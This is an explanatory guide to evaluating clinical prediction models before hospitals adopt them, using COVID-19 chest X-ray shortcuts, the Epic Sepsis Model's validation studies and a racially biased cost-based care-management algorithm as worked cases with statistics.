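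DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model can pass an external test while relying on shortcuts. At new hospitals, their networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them from the front. If staff do this at every hospital, a model can use the beam's direction to find sick patients, and its external AUC will look good.

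Developers can test for some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single irrelevant clue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found both clues in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset could pass both tests and still have markers in the corners of its images that reveal the label.

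### What to ask about the data

*A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use. A reviewer therefore can't approve a dataset in general, only for a particular use case. The faults in the COVID-19 models suggest these questions:

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Stop the proposal if |
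|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Each source, its dates, and how many patients with and without the condition it supplied | The developer cannot name the sources, or one source supplied the ill patients and another the well ones |
| Who is missing? | Age, sex, ethnicity, severity and care setting, compared with the hospital's own patients | The hospital would use the tool on a group absent from the data, with no plan to test it on them first |
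| Who made the labels, and how? | The written definition, the people or software that applied it, and how often labellers agreed | Nobody can explain the labels, or labellers agreed little more often than chance would produce |
| Do missing values reflect care? | The share missing for each input, among patients with and without the outcome | The pattern of gaps predicts the outcome almost as well as the full model does |
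| Do equipment and coding match? | Scanner makes, image settings, units and codes, plus a test on local data | They differ from the hospital's, and the vendor refuses a local test |
| Did the developer keep the test data apart? | The method for splitting patients, a search for duplicates, and results from an outside hospital | Patients overlap, or the developer cannot rule it out, and there is no clean test to use instead |

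If the training and test patients overlap, the proposal could go back for a new test on patients who were not in the training data. A model trained on ill patients from one source and well patients from another probably needs new training data. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that each institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases.

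A reviewer can use Zech's simplest check for provenance, which is to ask how well the hospital, department and scanner alone would predict the label. The vendor should also give a separate AUC for each hospital. A pooled AUC well above all of these, like Zech's 0.931, suggests that the model's predictions depend partly on where the images came from.

Published reports often don't show which patients are missing from the data. Of the 37 deep learning papers that passed the screen by Roberts and colleagues, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups. Commercial developers may keep better records than researchers did in a pandemic, but they seldom publish them, so the reviewer will usually have to ask the vendor. The range of disease in the data also matters. Journals tend to publish striking cases, so a training set taken from their figures may include few mild cases,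 for which early diagnosis would be most useful. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* gives the example of dermatology models, which often do worse on dark skin and uncommon conditions because their training images mostly show fair skin and common conditions.

A raw agreement rate can make labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two radiologists read 100 X-rays and each calls 10 of them positive. If they agree on five of the positives, they also agree on 85 negatives, for 90% agreement overall. Yet each radiologist's positive calls have only an even chance of support from the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

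kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each called 10% of images positive at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa here is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on one radiologist's calls would learn that radiologist's habits as well as the signs of disease.

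Labels that come from software need the same scrutiny. Zech and colleagues labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays with a program that they had trained on 405 reports. The program marked an X-ray as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two institutions used. They think this may partly explain why pneumonia appeared so common there. A reviewer should read the label's definition before the performance figures, and ask whether the label is a proxy for something else, as when cost is used to represent illness.

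Missing values can be informative because staff decide what to measure. A doctor who suspects sepsis will often order a blood lactate test, so a patient with no lactate result is usually someone nobody was worried about. A model can learn to treat the missing result as a sign of health. It will then mostly repeat what the doctor already thought, and it may fail at a hospital that orders the test for everyone. Signs of treatment cause a similar problem in images. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that has learned to look for the tube could miss the patients who still need one. Inputs that staff record only after acting are a related risk, as the Epic Sepsis Model illustrates.

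Equipment and coding need to be tested on local data, because the data can differ even when the specifications match. A model that expects blood glucose in mg/dL will read a normal 5.5 mmol/L as a life-threatening low. The test data should also be recent. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free program that summarises a large chest X-ray dataset and picks out images for someone to inspect.

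The developer has to split the data by patient so that two scans of the same person, or two slices of one CT scan, can't end up in both the training and test sets. The developer should also choose the alarm threshold before looking at the test results. Most of the papers Roberts and colleagues reviewed reported sensitivity and specificity without stating the threshold, so a hospital could not have known what setting to use.

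### What the published checklists cover

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the checklist that Roberts and colleagues used. It has 16 questions about model development and 18 about testing, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. An assessor answers each question on a scale from yes to no, or records that there is no information, and then rates each area as low, high or unclear concern. The assessor separately rates applicability, meaning whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the assessor's intended use. That rating makes the tool useful to hospitals, and its intended users include health professionals deciding whether to buy or use a model.

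PROBAST+AI would catch most of the 2020 faults. Its questions cover whether the data sources were appropriate, whether the participants were representative, whether the outcome was defined the same way for everyone and whether the developers avoided leakage between training and test data. None of its 34 questions directly covers how often labellers agreed or which scanners took the images. It is also weaker on shortcuts. Using the earlier version, Roberts and colleagues could not judge the predictors in 38 of the 62 papers, because a deep learning network creates its own features, which nobody can list. The new version also lets an assessor rate a model as low risk without any external test if the developers used a large dataset, validated the model internally and did well in the other three areas. A hospital should probably not accept this exception for imaging models, because Zech's network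 was trained on tens of thousands of images and internal testing still overstated its performance.

The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, focus on the people in the data. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, they call for open reporting of a dataset's limitations and biases, and ask developers to investigate how bias could enter their work. More than 350 people from 58 countries voted on drafts, and a committee of patients and members of the public guided the project. Of the three, the recommendations are the best for checking who is missing from a dataset. They do not rate a model's performance figures, so a reviewer would still need PROBAST+AI to judge whether an AUC is credible.

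*The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for judging training and test data, based on a systematic literature review. Its five headings are measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. The first two direct a reviewer to the equipment and the age of the data, which PROBAST+AI covers only indirectly. But METRIC assesses the data rather than the study, so it can miss errors in how a developer uses an excellent dataset, such as putting the same patient in both the training and test sets.

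All three depend on developers disclosing what they did. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the original PROBAST partly because many of the studies did not report the information needed for the new version. It says a full assessment would have been "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". Reviewers of published studies often have to leave such gaps unfilled, but a hospital can ask the vendor for the missing information and hold the proposal until it gets an answer.

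## The Epic Sepsis Model: outcome definition, timing and local testing

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis early because signs such as fever and a fast heart rate have many other causes. Epic developed the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff before the condition became obvious.

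The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The software recalculated each inpatient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and could alert staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

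Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, so many already had the data the model needed in that software. Federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis care, which gave managers another reason to want a warning tool.

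### The Michigan test

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if its record met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

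At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and caught the other 843, for a sensitivity of 33%. The remaining 6,128 flags were false alarms among 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, so the specificity was about 83%. The PPV is then:

PPV = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they re-evaluated patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

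Of the 843 patients, 660 were already getting treatment and did not need the warning. The other 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged. A hospital considering the model should care most about this ratio, because it leaves out the patients who were already being treated.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital would do before launch and had chosen a low threshold. Epic said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit doctors and ward nurses. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

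The point about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. Changing the threshold cannot improve an AUC of 0.63, and the first version's weights were fixed, so a hospital could tune little else. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Whether finding them justifies checking nearly 7,000 patients depends on how long each check takes and who does it.

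### What a reviewer could have caught

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and coding practices vary between hospitals and even departments. A model trained on the codes therefore partly predicts which patients will be billed for sepsis.

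The developers also had to define when each case began, and they chose the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it, although its purpose was to find the cases they would miss.

Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs. This can cause label leakage, in which a model uses information that exists only because someone already suspects the outcome. Suppose a patient's score is 4 at noon. At 1 p.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, at 2 p.m. the score rises to 12, and at 3 p.m. the record meets the definition of sepsis. A test that includes every score before 3 p.m. would count this as an hour's warning from the model, even though the doctor ordered antibiotics an hour before the score rose.

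Evidence of a timing problem was public two years before the Michigan study. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals in Colorado. One co-author worked for Epic. The model did better than the hospitals' existing early warning score, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62 and a PPV of 44% against 33%. But it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, so staff may already have suspected sepsis in some of these patients.

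The Colorado PPV is much higher than Michigan's 12%, but the two are hard to compare. Bennett and colleagues also used billing codes, which identified sepsis in 18% of their hospitalisations. Their figures imply a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of about 81%. With Michigan's prevalence of 6.6%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of only 20%. About three-quarters of the gap between the two PPVs therefore comes from the difference in sepsis prevalence, which depends partly on how each team defined sepsis.

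A reviewer could have found both problems by asking what counted as a case, what time the developers assigned to it, and which inputs depended on a clinician's suspicion. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, so a hospital should have been able to get the answers.

### Counting only the early predictions

Epic told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model worked before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least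 one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

They then scored the same model three times, with an alert threshold of 6:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

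A vendor could quote a correctly calculated AUC of 0.87 for this model. In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the prevalence, so a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

The AUC also depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. It was 0.61 for predictions made before the first fluid order but 0.53 for those made before the first blood culture order. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model probably gained much of its accuracy from that suspicion.

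A less damaging explanation for some of the drop is that less information is available early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this effect from any reliance on clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that early prediction was hard for any model and that Epic's also relied on clinicians' orders.

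The test may also slightly understate the model's performance. It used each patient's highest score in the period that counted. This period was often short for sepsis patients, since half met the criteria within five hours. A patient without sepsis or any of these orders could contribute scores from a stay of several days. More scores mean more chances of a high one, which might explain an AUC below 0.5. Even so, the study provides no evidence that this version found sepsis before doctors did.

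### Results at other hospitals

The first version's performance varied widely between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In very sick patients, sepsis may be hard to distinguish from their other conditions. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, although the need for them is greatest where sepsis is most common.

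*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits in Houston. The alert appeared in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis (41%), but its sensitivity within a six-hour window for sepsis was 14.7%.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, and Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. A hospital can also retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally tuned copies on 227,091 encounters at four health systems:

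| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians' first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

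Version 2 outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site and every threshold, and most of its advantage remained when only predictions before the first order counted. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results, since the score needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1.

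The sensitivity figures also leave out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital counted those cases as missed, a sensitivity of 60% would fall to about 42%.

Sepsis-3 does not completely solve the problem with the outcome definition. In this study, a patient had to receive a culture and antibiotics to count as a case. If the model correctly flagged a patient whom nobody treated, that alert would count as a false alarm.

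Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the model's performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran a locally trained copy of version 2 silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and evaluated its predictions for the same 198,494 encounters against three definitions. The PPV and warning time are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

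| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model has its highest AUC under the SEP-1 definition but a much lower PPV than under Sepsis-3, partly because fewer than half as many cases meet SEP-1. A vendor with results for all three definitions could choose whichever looked best.

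The AUC also depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, very few of whom had sepsis. They are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Dutta and colleagues concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Performance dropped slightly at most when blood cultures or antibiotics marked recognition. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75, so the model may still benefit from some early suspicion by clinicians.

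Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke Health developed for its own hospitals in North Carolina, also did well at Summa Health, a community health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 of Summa's emergency department encounters from 2020 and 2021 in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, which is good evidence that a model from an academic centre can rank patients well in a different kind of hospital. But the study used past records, so it could not show whether Summa's staff would have treated anyone sooner. The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the PPV over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so many of the alerts would still have been false.

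### Did patients do better?

There is some evidence that even the first version helped patients. MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or care with an alert for doctors and pharmacists, and reported better outcomes with the alert, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* model. Epic has also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to lower sepsis mortality. Dutta and colleagues discuss what appears to be the published version, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the hospital introduced the alert. They warn that the study relied on billing codes and that staff paying more attention to sepsis may have found milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment stayed the same. Kamran and colleagues cite another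 study, which found that the model did not speed up antibiotics.

The MetroHealth result can be consistent with the poor early predictions. An alert that arrives after a doctor orders a culture may be useless for detecting sepsis, but it could still prompt a pharmacist to get the antibiotics to the patient faster. When a hospital tests a proposal for early detection, it should exclude predictions made after the first order, but if the proposal is for faster treatment of suspected sepsis, it can count those made up until the patient receives the drug.

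### A local test in five steps

A hospital could have found most of these problems before launch. The steps below use sepsis as an example but apply to any model that repeatedly updates a patient's risk.

1. **Fix the outcome and the prediction time.** The team writes down which patients count, what makes a case, when the case begins and the latest moment at which a warning would still be useful. Clinicians then read a sample of records to see whether the definition picks out patients they would call septic. At Mass General Brigham, the team checked 35 records. The onset in the definition may be too late as a deadline. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* times reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A warning three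 hours before onset could therefore come four hours too late. Reading a written case is easier than spotting sepsis on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

2. **Set the pass marks before anyone sees the results.** These should come from the work the hospital can do. Suppose a hospital has five sepsis cases a day and a nurse who can check 15 flagged patients. It decides that the tool must catch at least half of the cases before any clinician's order, which means 2.5 true alarms among no more than 15 flags, or a PPV of at least 17%. With the early-prediction figures from Kamran and colleagues, version 1 would catch one case a day and raise 20 flags, so it fails on both counts. With the figures for the whole stay, it would seem to catch four cases and raise 25 flags, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that it only needed another nurse. The marks should also cover the cost of missed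 cases, which helped to sink Stanford's sepsis proposal.

3. **Run the tool on past data.** The test patients must not overlap with those used for local training. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. The team should replay each record using only what was in it at the time, because a result that staff entered at 4 p.m. could not have informed a score at 2 p.m., even if the blood sample dates from noon. The hospital's current alert should run on the same patients, as it did in Colorado, since a new tool needs to improve on what staff already have.

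4. **Run it silently on live data.** The trial has to last long enough to collect enough cases. Measuring a sensitivity of around 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 cases of sepsis, or 11 weeks at five a day. A small hospital might need a year, or could pool its results with similar hospitals that use the same version and settings.

5. **Compare the inputs and outputs with those from the past data.** For each input, the team compares units, ranges and the share of missing values. It then recalculates a sample of live scores from the stored records and investigates any that differ. Default values need particular care. At Mass General Brigham, the model treated a blank oxygen field as meaning that the patient was breathing ordinary air, which would be wrong on any ward that recorded oxygen somewhere else. Finally, the team checks the results against the pass marks, including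 separately for the emergency department, wards and intensive care. In predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours, the model's AUC there was 0.90, 0.82 and 0.76 respectively.

The test should cover the alert rule as well as the score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used silent data from 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running without local training. When they took one score per hospitalisation, the usual method, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when they assessed the predictions hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Staff respond to alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to what they would experience.

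Other teams got better results for individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours. Local training and how performance was calculated may each explain part of the difference. The Tufts researchers calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged it, so the higher rate of sepsis soon after arrival could not raise the model's score.

The two studies that examined muting also differ on whether it helps. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. In the Tufts data, the same eight-hour silence lowered the AUC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think that an early false alarm can suppress a later alert that staff need. A hospital can simulate different muting rules on the silent data before choosing one, but this won't show how clinicians respond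 to the timing of alerts.

### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial measures a model's predictions, but the benefit to patients depends on what staff do with them. It cannot show whether nurses will read the alerts or stop trusting them after a week of false alarms, or whether doctors will give unnecessary antibiotics to patients the model wrongly flags. It can count the patients the model flagged before anyone acted, but not how many of them would have recovered faster with an earlier warning. Answering these questions requires a pilot with a comparison group.

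The model can also appear more accurate once the alerts are live, because doctors act on them. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders count towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues collected their data after launch and acknowledge this risk, but found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed much at any of the four sites. Doctors' responses to alerts can also distort later training data. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, warns that the tool may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis and that any retraining has to allow for this.

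Replacing a live tool is harder to test than introducing a new one. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied already relied on version 1 for patient care, so they could not turn off all alerts and run both versions silently. But they could keep version 1 running in the background after the switch, which let the researchers compare the two.

The results of even a good silent trial can become outdated within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted version 1's alerts at a threshold of 6. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the remaining patients were very ill, so some of the extra alerts may have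 been correct. Even so, nurses at Michigan could not keep up with the alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

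## A care-management algorithm: how bias risk is assessed

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nursing team and more primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the largest of these algorithms and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, although race was not an input.

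Researchers usually have to study a commercial algorithm without access to its inner workings, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and the definition of what it predicted. They also had health records and insurance claims from a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its care-management programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

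The researchers then compared each score with the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Doctors may diagnose some groups more readily than others, so a count of diagnoses could mislead, but clinical measurements also showed that Black patients were in worse health. At the same score, they had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

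### Why the algorithm looked fair

The algorithm's label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. This was a proxy label for the need for care, because the programme was meant to find patients who needed care. The proxy was plausible, since sicker people cost more on average, and most of the industry used it.

The algorithm was well calibrated to cost for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. A vendor could have shown a hospital these accurate figures as evidence of fairness.

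The bias came from the gap between needing care and receiving it. Black patients had $1,801 less spent on their care each year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. The researchers also cite evidence that Black patients have less trust in the health system and that some doctors perceive them differently.

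Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending for a White patient and $2,500 for a Black patient. A perfect cost model would give the same score, $12,000, to both a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with 4.8. Improving the model's accuracy cannot close this gap, because its cost predictions are already perfect.

A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The algorithm's score was roughly calibrated for cost but not for illness, so a calibration result needs to specify the outcome. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) notes that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

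Simple averages would have been even more misleading. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but only 12% higher costs and slightly higher scores. They made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, so a reviewer who didn't compare patients' health might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

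### What a correction would change

The researchers simulated a programme without the bias to estimate how it affected selection. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected at the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

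The 46.5% comes from a simulation that compared patients using their actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which an algorithm would not know in advance. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and the change was smaller than in the simulation. The table covers the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk among those the researchers had kept out of training.

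| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would still prefer the first model. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that these programmes mostly work by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost or illness suits their purpose better.

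When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model's design. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data reduce that concern for this product, but other products need their own tests.

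### Groups, harm and label

A hospital could have found this problem before a pilot, but probably not with a single fairness score. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that checklists exist but no agreed quantitative method does for routinely assessing bias in deployed models. A workable order is to name the groups and the harm, examine the label, check who is in the data, measure performance by group, trace who receives the benefit, and then choose a remedy. The order matters because performance figures are hard to interpret until the hospital knows the label is sound.

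The reviewers start by writing down which patients could lose out and how. Each entry should be specific enough to test. For example, "Black patients who are as ill as White patients are less likely to get a care-management nurse" specifies the groups, the benefit and the comparison to make, while "bias against minority patients" is too vague. Earlier studies found that models predicting death in intensive care, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks performed worse for patients of lower socioeconomic status, which a review limited to race and sex would miss. The list should also include combinations that clinicians have reason to worry about, such as older women who need an interpreter.

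A reviewer can check the label by listing the steps required before an ill patient counts as a case. A patient appears in cost data only after seeking care, getting an appointment, receiving treatment and having someone bill for it. If any of those steps is harder for one group, the label will understate that group's illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a question on whether the predicted outcome is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. A reviewer should ask for evidence to support a yes, ideally a comparison of health between groups with the same algorithm score, using a health measure other than the label.

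A count of chronic conditions has a milder form of the same problem, because it includes only conditions that someone has diagnosed. Laboratory results measure illness more directly, but they exist only for patients who had the test. There may be no perfect label, and a developer who admits this and shows results for two or three imperfect ones is more convincing than one who defends a single choice.

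Inputs can also measure access to care. The checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these has much to do with strokes, but all appear more often in the records of people who see doctors often. Such a model could give a falsely low risk to someone who rarely sees a doctor.

### How many patients had the outcome

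The hospital next checks that the test data include enough patients from each group. The number who had the outcome matters more than the total, because sensitivity is calculated only from those patients.

Suppose a subgroup contains 40 patients who developed the condition and the tool flagged 32 of them. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but with so few events it could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. The approximate 95% margin of error is:

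1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ events) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40) = 0.12

The true sensitivity could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. Halving the margin requires four times as many events. A margin of five points requires about 246 events, or about 4,900 patients in the subgroup alone if 5% of them have the condition.

Comparing two groups is harder still. If the tool's true sensitivity is 80% in a majority group with 400 events and 70% in a minority group with 40, a standard significance test would miss this ten-point gap roughly three times in four. A vendor who reports "no significant difference between groups" may have had too few patients to find one. The vendor should report the largest gap that the data can't rule out, along with the number of events in each group.

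Testing many subgroups, by contrast, raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, even if the tool works equally well for everyone. It helps to name the most important groups in advance and to check whether a gap reappears in a second year or at another hospital.

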